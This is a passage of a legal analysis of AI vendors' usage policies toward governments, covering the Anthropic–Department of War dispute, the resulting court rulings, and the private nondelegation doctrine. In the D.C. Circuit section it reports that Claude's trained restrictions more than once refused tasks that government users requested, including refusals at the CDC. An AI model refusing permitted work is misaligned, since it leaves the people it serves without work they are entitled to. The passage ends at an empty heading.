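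Berger, a legal scholar, sees the case as evidence that companies as well as governments now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance. He thinks this power can be useful, since courts tend to defer to security services, but he worries about which uses a company would block. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, the same objection could apply to an intelligence officer's use of Excel. He also expects security agencies to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cutoffs become common.

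Microsoft has since started to revise its review of national security customers before they sign, and has given employees an anonymous way to report concerns. If it refused a sale at that stage, it would not have to detect a breach later. Microsoft had already screened requests from the Israeli government in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, when it provided emergency help with the search for hostages, approving some requests and denying others.

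### American police and their contractors

A simpler kind of enforcement is to refuse a request. Contractors for federal law enforcement agencies asked Anthropic for permission to use Claude for certain tasks, including surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic declined. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that two senior Trump administration officials complained about this to the news site Semafor in September 2025.

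The contractors asked first, so Anthropic did not have to detect or switch off anything. This method takes the vendor little effort, but it works only on customers who ask. A contractor that went ahead without asking might have gone undetected, depending on how it reached the model. There was also no procedure for contesting the answer. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, and Albergotti noted that the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context. Anthropic declined to comment. When Anthropic rewrote its law enforcement rules that summer, it said the new wording didn't change what it allowed.

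The agencies lost the use of Claude for those tasks, which the officials did not describe in detail. A rival might have accepted some of the work. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring," which Albergotti took to leave room for lawful monitoring by police. But the officials said Claude was the only leading model cleared for some top secret work. Albergotti did not report whether the contractors found another supplier.

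Police forces had more alternatives in June 2020, when three large companies restricted face recognition during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM left the general-purpose face recognition business, Amazon stopped police use of its Rekognition service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it. Executives made these decisions within four days. They did not accuse any department of breaking a contract, and departments had no way to appeal.

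Police lost little in practice. Microsoft said it had not been selling face recognition to American police departments. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known police user of Amazon's Rekognition, had to stop using it to compare suspects' pictures with its jail photographs. But specialist firms such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia continued to sell to police, and Clearview said publicly that it would do so.

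Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. When the Justice Department disclosed in 2024 an FBI project that used Rekognition, Amazon replied that the moratorium covered only face comparison by police in criminal investigations. Rekognition can also search images for objects such as weapons. Microsoft wrote its position into its AI code of conduct for customers, which now bans face recognition for American police.

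### Meta's exception for national security

Meta, by contrast, lifted a restriction for government users. The usage policy for its Llama models prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception, made on its own authority, for American defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Other suppliers were also becoming available to the agencies. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses that January, and Anthropic was about to offer Claude to defence agencies through Palantir.

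Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Meta can train the model to refuse some requests, but users can often remove those refusals with further training, and Meta cannot monitor a copy or switch it off. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorized but had no practical way to stop it. The ban had mainly affected organizations whose lawyers check licences, and these were the organizations that benefited from the exception. In 2025 Meta extended the exception to more American allies in Europe and Asia, and to NATO and European Union institutions.

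### How easily agencies switch

The government's own ban on Claude in early 2026 gives some further evidence that agencies and their contractors can replace a model, at least on paper. When the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to stop using Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini remained available, as a spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. One of Anthropic's business partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

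An FDA employee who spoke anonymously to the news site NOTUS disagreed. For serious scientific work, the employee said, "there is no substitute," and the ban would wipe out 18 months of effort, including a year of training reviewers to write prompts. This is one person's opinion, and newer models from other vendors may have closed the gap. But a list of available products leaves out the experience an agency loses when it switches. The FDA could not copy its reviewers' experience with Claude to another model the way Unit 8200 could copy its recordings to another cloud.

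Wei and Shu propose that armed forces prepare for such losses by treating every vendor's model as a replaceable part. The state would own the surrounding software, which would choose a model for each task, apply the state's own restrictions, keep the logs and require human approval for serious actions. If a vendor withdrew, the software would send the work to another model or continue with reduced functions. Civilian agencies could do the same, although their staff would still have to learn how each new model behaves. A police department with a single subscription is also unlikely to pay for a second one it may never need.

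## The fight over "any lawful use" and what the courts decided

The government's ban on Claude followed months of negotiation between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In the fall of 2025 they were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision) and on mass surveillance of Americans.

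On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every AI vendor. In a memo on the department's AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured." The order appeared under a heading calling for less "Utopian Idealism" and more "Hard-Nosed Realism." The provision lets the department use a model for anything the law doesn't forbid, even if the vendor's usage policy prohibits it. Other model developers accepted this standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

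### Anthropic's two limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Its main objection to mass surveillance was that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

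The weapons limit resembles a manufacturer's warning that a product isn't fit for some purpose, and Anthropic could lift it once a better model passed its tests. A better model would make the surveillance problem worse, because the main problem is a gap in the law. A company that forbids a use because of such a gap is making a judgment people usually expect from a legislature, even if the judgment covers only its own product. Amodei saw it differently, writing on January 15 that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave," and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

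The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic wanted. In a March 2 memo, Michael wrote that the company had claimed an approval role in the "operational decision chain." He later explained in a court declaration that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. The District Court described this as an offer to permit exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies. Both descriptions could fit the same conversation, because an offer of exceptions makes a ban more flexible but also gives the company a say in an operation if the department has to call for an exception while an attack is under way.

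They also disagree about a remark that an Anthropic executive made to one of the department's software vendors during a military operation. Michael said the executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in the operation. The records the department gave the court don't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the operation. Anthropic took no step to stop the use, and before the designation Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

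### From ultimatum to designation

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but gave it until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

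Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei said in a public statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions," but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

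Michael finished a four-page memo on March 2, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's information technology contracts and from subcontracts to do the agency's work.

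Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under section 3252 start in a district court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in Washington and one in California.

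### The operational argument and the company's reply

The government's best argument is that a vendor's restrictions could make its technology unreliable in an emergency. A ban on "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare" has unclear edges, so someone has to decide whether a particular operation violates it. If a prime contractor has promised Anthropic to respect the ban, its lawyers may hesitate when a commander needs an answer. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that a vendor who can change, withhold or attach conditions to a critical technology may put operations at risk, even without intending sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use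 of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems.

Michael also argued that because AI models are opaque, a vendor that distrusted the department's plans could change how a new version behaved in ways that might be hard to detect. The department added that ending its own purchases would not remove Claude from its contractors' products, which is why it wanted a power that covered subcontractors.

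Anthropic replied that it had been open about its limits. The department had used Claude since 2024 with both limits in place, had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had praised the model. Anthropic was willing to let the department switch to another supplier and to help with the move. A supplier that announces what it will not sell and for what purposes gives the customer a chance to plan around the refusal, which a saboteur would not do. The company also argued that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

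The technical part of the government's case is weak, since Anthropic cannot access a deployed model and the department tests each new model before using it. The worry about unclear limits is harder to answer, because a contractor's hesitation would be a problem even if the model worked perfectly. But the department could have addressed it by changing suppliers. Anthropic's offer of an orderly exit appears sincere from the emails, but it was less useful to a department that had built Claude into classified systems and could not replace it in a week.

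### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks on the night of February 27, hours after Hegseth's post. The agreement allowed use for "all lawful purposes," the term that Anthropic had rejected. It covered the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits, but mostly by citing existing law. The department could not use the models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or its own policy required human control. The department's handling of private information for intelligence work had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other listed authorities. After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording within days that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

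Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out that the wording OpenAI first published didn't give the company an independent right to forbid lawful uses, which Anthropic had wanted for itself. For example, OpenAI's weapons clause allows weapons that fire without a person's approval if the department's policy allows them, while Anthropic's limit would have prohibited them regardless. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons, and the department can revise it.

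The added wording brought the two companies' positions on surveillance closer together. American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers and argued that they needed no warrant. Under OpenAI's first text, the department could have used the models to analyse such data if its lawyers considered it lawful. The later text covers purchased data, but it restricts only intentional surveillance and ties that limit to applicable law. An analyst who searches a database for foreign targets and picks up data on thousands of Americans might not have violated the limit.

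A promise to obey the law still has some value to a vendor. OpenAI would ordinarily have no standing to sue over illegal surveillance of other people, but the promise makes illegal use of its models a breach of contract. To act on the breach, OpenAI would have to find out about it and disagree with the department's lawyers about what the law means. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell what remedies it would have.

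In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." He was criticizing a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. OpenAI planned to run its models in the cloud with its own safeguards and to involve staff with security clearances. This arrangement would let it block some requests as they arrived, which Anthropic could not do on the department's systems. OpenAI accepted weaker legal limits but may have had better tools for enforcing them.

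### The California ruling

District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. On August 27, she ruled that Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252 were all unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment.

Lin rejected the government's argument that the case involved only a contract negotiation and no speech. She wrote that Anthropic "was engaging in protected speech" when it told the department and the public what its limits were and why it had them. She relied partly on the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Janus*, which held that bargaining between a state and a public employees' union can concern matters of great public importance, and she reasoned that the limits on government use of AI were also such a matter.

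Anthropic also had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Michael had written in his memo that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" raised the risk. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin held that the government had not proved this. The limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Michael had also kept negotiating after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, and officials later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for sensitive work.

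This reasoning protects what Anthropic said about its limits more clearly than it protects the limits themselves. Lin asked whether the company's "contracting position alone" would have led to the same measures. That question would have made little sense if the refusal were itself protected speech, because the government could not have relied on it either. She seems to have accepted that a department may respond to a refusal by taking its business elsewhere. Courts usually give the government more room when it manages its own contracts, but Lin held that a permanent ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies went well beyond managing contracts. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

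The due process ruling concerned notice. Because the designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, the government had to warn the company first unless there was an emergency, and Lin found none. She also thought a warning would have helped, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken assumption in Michael's memo that it could disable Claude during an operation. She cited as authority a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of military companies.

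Lin also found that the designation violated section 3252. That section defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. She read this as referring to covert acts, and thought a supplier did not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's boycott.

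Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution authorized the president to issue it. Lin held that the company's brief references to procurement statutes and to Congress's power over spending did not prove this. The claim concerned the division of power between the president and Congress, so losing it does not affect whether a company may set rules for an agency.

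The department remained free to change suppliers. Lin's March order did not require it to use Claude, and her final ruling allowed agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had less success in Washington. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called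 the model "a fundamental black box."

On September 25, Judges Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. He cited three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and the parties had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in an overseas operation. The department was therefore uncertain whether Claude would perform as it needed.

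Lin had found some of the same events harmless. The best-known refusals were at the CDC, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the overseas operation. The majority apparently considered it enough that the episodes made the department doubt the product, even if nobody at Anthropic had meant any harm.

That view is easier to defend under section 4713 than under section 3252. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary," and it included the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Training a model to refuse a task could count as manipulating its design, at least if the word doesn't imply deceit. But the phrase comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones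 before it. Kevin Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could cover OpenAI and Google too. An agency head would still have to find in writing that exclusion was necessary and less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, still complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling added to contractors' uncertainty.

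The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. On due process, Katsas held that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but it lets an agency head delay the notice for an urgent national security interest. On the First Amendment, he held that the department had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term" that the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

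The two courts reached different conclusions about why the government acted, partly because they reviewed different measures. Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott were the best evidence of a wish to punish, since removing Claude from military networks doesn't require stopping a boot maker from using it. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, which is much more consistent with an ordinary wish to avoid an unsuitable product. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same public quarrel, and it is hard to believe that his motives for them differed.

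Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued in her dissent that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary probably left out a "not."

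On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive," and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by November 20, when Samuel Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

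Unless the full court intervenes, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Section 4713 does not support the wider measures that Lin struck down, such as the ban across all agencies and the boycott. The government had appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Whose rules the courts were judging

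Trump and Hegseth presented the dispute as a fight over who governs the military, and Michael wrote that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto." Neither court decided whether a private company may write rules for a public agency. Anthropic brought both cases, so the judges reviewed the government's actions against the company. The government defended itself with procurement and national security law and did not ask for a ruling that the usage policy had unlawfully transferred public power. That request would have been awkward because the department had worked under the policy since 2024.

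Both courts treated Anthropic's limits as proposed contract terms that the department could turn down. Lin considered the designation unnecessary because a department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Katsas thought the department could lawfully exclude a supplier for refusing an essential term. Under either view, the limits would bind the department only while it chose to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

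The courts did not have to consider whether the government could have made Anthropic sell Claude without the limits. Hegseth raised that possibility on February 24 by mentioning the Defense Production Act, but he never used the Act. It clearly lets the government move its orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. It is much less clear that the government could use it to force a company to supply a product on terms the company has never offered to anyone, or to train a new version without its usual refusals. If the government did have that power, a vendor's limits would hold only as long as the government tolerated them, even where no other supplier could replace the product.

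## The private nondelegation doctrine applied to usage policies

Nobody in the Anthropic cases asked a court to strike down a usage policy as an unlawful transfer of public power. Such a challenge would probably rely on the private nondelegation doctrine. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine over more than a century, mostly in disputes about land, coal and railroads, and has never set out its elements in one place.

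### Neighbours, coal producers and tobacco growers

The earliest cases concerned neighbours' power over each other's land. An ordinance in Richmond, Virginia, let the owners of two thirds of the property along a street require the city to set a minimum distance between buildings and the street. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because it let some owners control another owner's land without any standard to guide them. In *Roberge* (1928), the Court struck down a Seattle rule under which a home for the elderly poor could put up a larger building only if two thirds of the nearby owners consented. The neighbours could refuse out of selfishness or whim, and no official could overrule them.

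In *Cusack* (1917), by contrast, the Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the owners on the block agreed. The Court reasoned that the city had imposed the ban itself and the neighbours could only lift it.

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a federal law that let the producers of two thirds of the nation's coal, together with representatives of most of the miners, set maximum working hours for every mine. A producer that refused to comply paid a much higher tax. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the large producers were regulating their competitors.

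Congress soon gave private parties roles that the Court accepted. Under a law the Court upheld in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the secretary of agriculture could require inspections at a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers voting approved. Congress had written the rule, and the growers decided only whether it would take effect at their market. Congress also rewrote the coal law so that producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), and courts still rely on its reasoning that private parties may help a public body that stays in charge.

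### Amtrak and the telephone fund

A 2008 law required Amtrak, the passenger railroad, to write performance standards jointly with the Federal Railroad Administration, and allowed an arbitrator to settle any disagreement between them. The standards affected freight railroads, which own most of the track Amtrak uses. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck the law down because it gave a private company as much power as the agency. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2015, holding that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose because the government had created it, supervised it and appointed most of its board.

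The freight railroads won again in 2016 on a different ground. The D.C. Circuit held that the law denied them due process by letting a self-interested company regulate its competitors for the use of the track. Amtrak's public status did not remove the conflict of interest. Two years later the court removed only the arbitration provision from the law, so the Railroad Administration could block any standard it disliked.

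*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the Supreme Court's latest decision on the doctrine. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas, and a private company makes the financial projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to set the payments. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they had any effect. The company, which the Court described as "just doing arithmetic," made no policy.

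### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the Act, even if the FTC disagreed with the policy. When commenters objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit struck down the law in November 2022, and Congress quickly amended it to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules.

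Three federal appeals courts have since agreed that the amendment fixed the rulemaking problem. They disagreed about the Authority's enforcement powers, which include investigating people, searching their property, fining them and suing them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit again upheld the whole law in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al*. The challengers had attacked the law on its face, so they had to show that no enforcement under it could be valid. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton responded with the example of a jockey caught on film overusing the crop. The Authority could penalize the jockey without a search or subpoena, and the FTC could review the penalty afresh. Sutton also thought the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to make the Authority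 ask permission before acting. The Authority had itself proposed such a rule for subpoenas and lawsuits.

The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions again on June 11, 2026. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) wrote that review after the fact comes too late. Private investigators had searched one veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a newly banned substance that he had left there. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, and the FTC declined to review the case. Duncan compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police department reviewing only the fines. He also held that the FTC could not require the Authority to get its permission before searching or suing, because Congress had assigned those powers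 to the Authority.

Duncan has the better argument about searches, since the FTC can cancel a fine but cannot undo a search. But some enforcement, like Sutton's example of the jockey, involves no search, so Sutton is more persuasive about the kind of challenge. He left room for people to contest particular cases, and cited a 2024 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA, the securities industry's private regulator, could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the decision, because the firm would have gone out of business by the time of a later review.

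The Supreme Court may have to settle the split. Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana have asked it to hear their case (Thornton, *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go*, 2026), and the Authority filed its response in August. *Off to the Races* (2026), a July summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reported that the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold and the Eighth Circuit had not yet issued a new decision.

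### Four questions for a usage policy

No court has reduced these cases to a checklist, but together they support four questions:

1. Did the government confer governmental power on the private party?
2. Does the private party's rule bind people who did not agree to it?
3. Does a public body keep the final say?
4. Does the private party have an interest that conflicts with the interests of the people it governs?

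The question about conferred power comes first because private parties often limit what others can do without government help. A landowner who refuses to sell a strip of land may stop a neighbour from building a garage, but that refusal is not legislation. The property owners in Richmond, by contrast, had no power over Eubank's house until the city gave it to them.

Suppose someone challenges Anthropic's rule that Claude may not suggest which tips a detective should follow up. No statute gave Anthropic the power to make this rule. If a legislature repealed every purchasing law, Anthropic could still decline to sell a service that ranks tips. The large coal producers, by contrast, could not have shortened a competitor's working day without the act of Congress.

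The challenger could reply that Congress did give vendors some power, because the federal preference for commercial products and customary licences lets vendors' terms into government contracts before any official has read them. This is probably the best argument that a statute is involved. But an agency may still reject an unsuitable licence, and procurement rules don't authorize vendors to govern anyone.

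A usage policy also imposes duties only on those who accept it. The police department agreed to the rule about tips. The policy may affect a crime victim or a benefits claimant, but it places no duties on them. The Seattle ordinance, by contrast, forbade the home's trustee to build without the neighbours' consent, whether or not the trustee had agreed to ask them. Courts applying the doctrine have looked for that kind of legal compulsion, and an indirect effect on someone else's case is probably not enough.

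The vendor's position is weakest on who has the final say. The FTC can now rewrite a horseracing rule, but no public body can rewrite Anthropic's usage policy. An agency can only negotiate, refuse the product or leave, though a federal agency that bought on GSA's terms can also reject a material change. The ability to leave helps the vendor's case somewhat, because it is similar to the SEC's power to withdraw FINRA's role as a regulator, which Duncan treated as one sign that the SEC is in charge.

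A challenger who alleged a conflict of interest would need evidence of it. The horse owners argued that people with ties to racing were regulating their competitors, but they lost because they offered only the officials' biographies and no proof of a financial stake. Anthropic's rule about tips may spare it bad publicity after a wrongful arrest, but it also reduces the company's sales. The challenge would be stronger against the common term that forbids customers to train competing models on a vendor's outputs. If a state university wanted to build its own model, the vendor would be restricting a potential competitor, much as the coal producers did.

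A court would probably find no delegation in an ordinary purchase, because the government has conferred no power on the vendor and the agency has consented to the terms. An agency that accepts a usage policy is closer to a tenant accepting a landlord's rules than to a coal company bound by its competitors' vote. No court has ruled on the question, and some arrangements are harder to classify.

### A sole supplier

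An agency's consent means less if only one company can do the work. Officials said this was true of Claude for some top secret tasks in 2025. A department in that position could either accept Anthropic's limits or go without Claude.

But market power alone probably doesn't turn a vendor's terms into a delegation. The large coal producers dominated their industry before 1935, and the Court objected only after Congress gave their decisions legal force. A department facing a monopoly has other remedies, such as antitrust law or building its own system.

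The answer could change if the government created the monopoly. Suppose a state law required every county benefits office to use one named vendor's model under that vendor's published terms. The county would have to obey the vendor by statute, so its signature on the contract would be weak evidence that it had consented. The horseracing law raises a similar problem, because owners and trainers must sign an agreement to follow the Authority's rules before they can take part in covered races. The Sixth Circuit left open how much they give up by signing and whether Congress may require them to do so.

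### A vendor that decides exceptions

A vendor that approves uses one at a time, as OpenAI does for law enforcement, decides what a particular agency may do in a particular case rather than only publishing a general rule. Like the neighbours in *Roberge*, it does not have to give reasons or follow any public standard.

A vendor's defence would start with *Cusack*, where the neighbours could only lift a billboard ban that the city had imposed. The comparison is imperfect because the vendor writes both the ban and the exceptions. The better defence is that the vendor controls only its own product. If OpenAI refuses to let a police force use its model to analyse a suspect's messages, detectives may still read the messages themselves or use other software. By contrast, the neighbours in Seattle could stop the new building altogether.

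That defence would fail if a public rule made the vendor's permission a condition of the police work itself. Suppose a city ordinance let officers search a face database only with the software vendor's approval. The ordinance would then give a private company a veto over a public power. To satisfy the doctrine, the city would need an official who could overrule the vendor and, on Duncan's reasoning, could do so before the vendor's decision took effect.

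### An agency that turns the policy into a rule for citizens

The doctrine applies most clearly when an agency imposes a vendor's policy on the public. Suppose a state unemployment office makes people file claims through an assistant built on Claude. The claimants are already subject to Anthropic's usage policy in the sense that Anthropic might block a claimant who breaks it. Now suppose the office adopts a regulation under which any claimant who violates the policy "as amended from time to time" loses a week's benefits.

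The regulation would give Anthropic's policy the force of law over people who had no real choice about accepting it, and would let the company change the policy without the state's approval. A claimant who followed the policy in October could lose money in November because of a revision that no official had read. This is close to what the Court rejected in *Carter Coal*, although Anthropic does not compete with the claimants.

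The office could avoid most of the problem by reviewing and adopting one dated version of the policy and approving any later changes itself. Anthropic could then only propose changes, like the coal producers after 1937. Legislatures have long adopted private building codes in much the same way.

### The Texas factors

States and cities face limits beyond the federal doctrine. *Eubank* and *Roberge* relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which binds state and local governments, but the separation of powers within a state depends on that state's constitution. Texas has one of the most detailed tests. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court considered a private foundation that the legislature had set up to rid cotton fields of an insect pest. The foundation could charge growers for the programme, and growers who did not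 pay risked losing their crops. The court applied eight factors and struck down the delegation.

The table applies those factors to a usage policy both in an ordinary purchase by a Texas benefits office and under the imagined regulation that penalizes claimants for breaking the policy as amended.

| Texas factor | Ordinary purchase | Regulation binding claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Does a state agency or another branch of government meaningfully review the private party's actions? | Not the text, though the office can refuse the product and a court can hear a contract dispute | No, unless the office approves each revision |
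| Do the people affected have adequate representation in the decisions? | No; vendors consult some customers, but claimants have no vote | No, although the office may take comments when it first adopts the regulation |
| Does the private party only make rules, or also apply them to individuals? | Both; the vendor can warn or suspend users | Both, if the office relies on the vendor to identify violations |
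| Does it have a financial or personal interest that may conflict with its public function? | It has commercial interests but no public function | Yes; it may revise the policy to protect itself from liability |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | No | No, unless another law makes a violation a crime |
| Is the delegation narrow in duration, extent and subject? | Fairly narrow: one product, for the length of the contract | No; it covers every future revision |
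| Does it have special qualifications for the task? | Yes for the model's behaviour, less so for public benefits | The same |
| Has the legislature provided sufficient standards to guide it? | No | No, unless the statute behind the regulation contains them |

In the ordinary purchase, the state probably hasn't delegated anything, so the factors, which measure whether a delegation goes too far, probably don't matter. If they did, the purchase would do badly on several, including review, representation and legislative standards. The regulation would clearly need to pass the test and would be at serious risk of failing it. The absence of criminal penalties and the vendor's expertise would help, but no public official would have chosen the rule that claimants broke.

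### The dispute over the doctrine's basis

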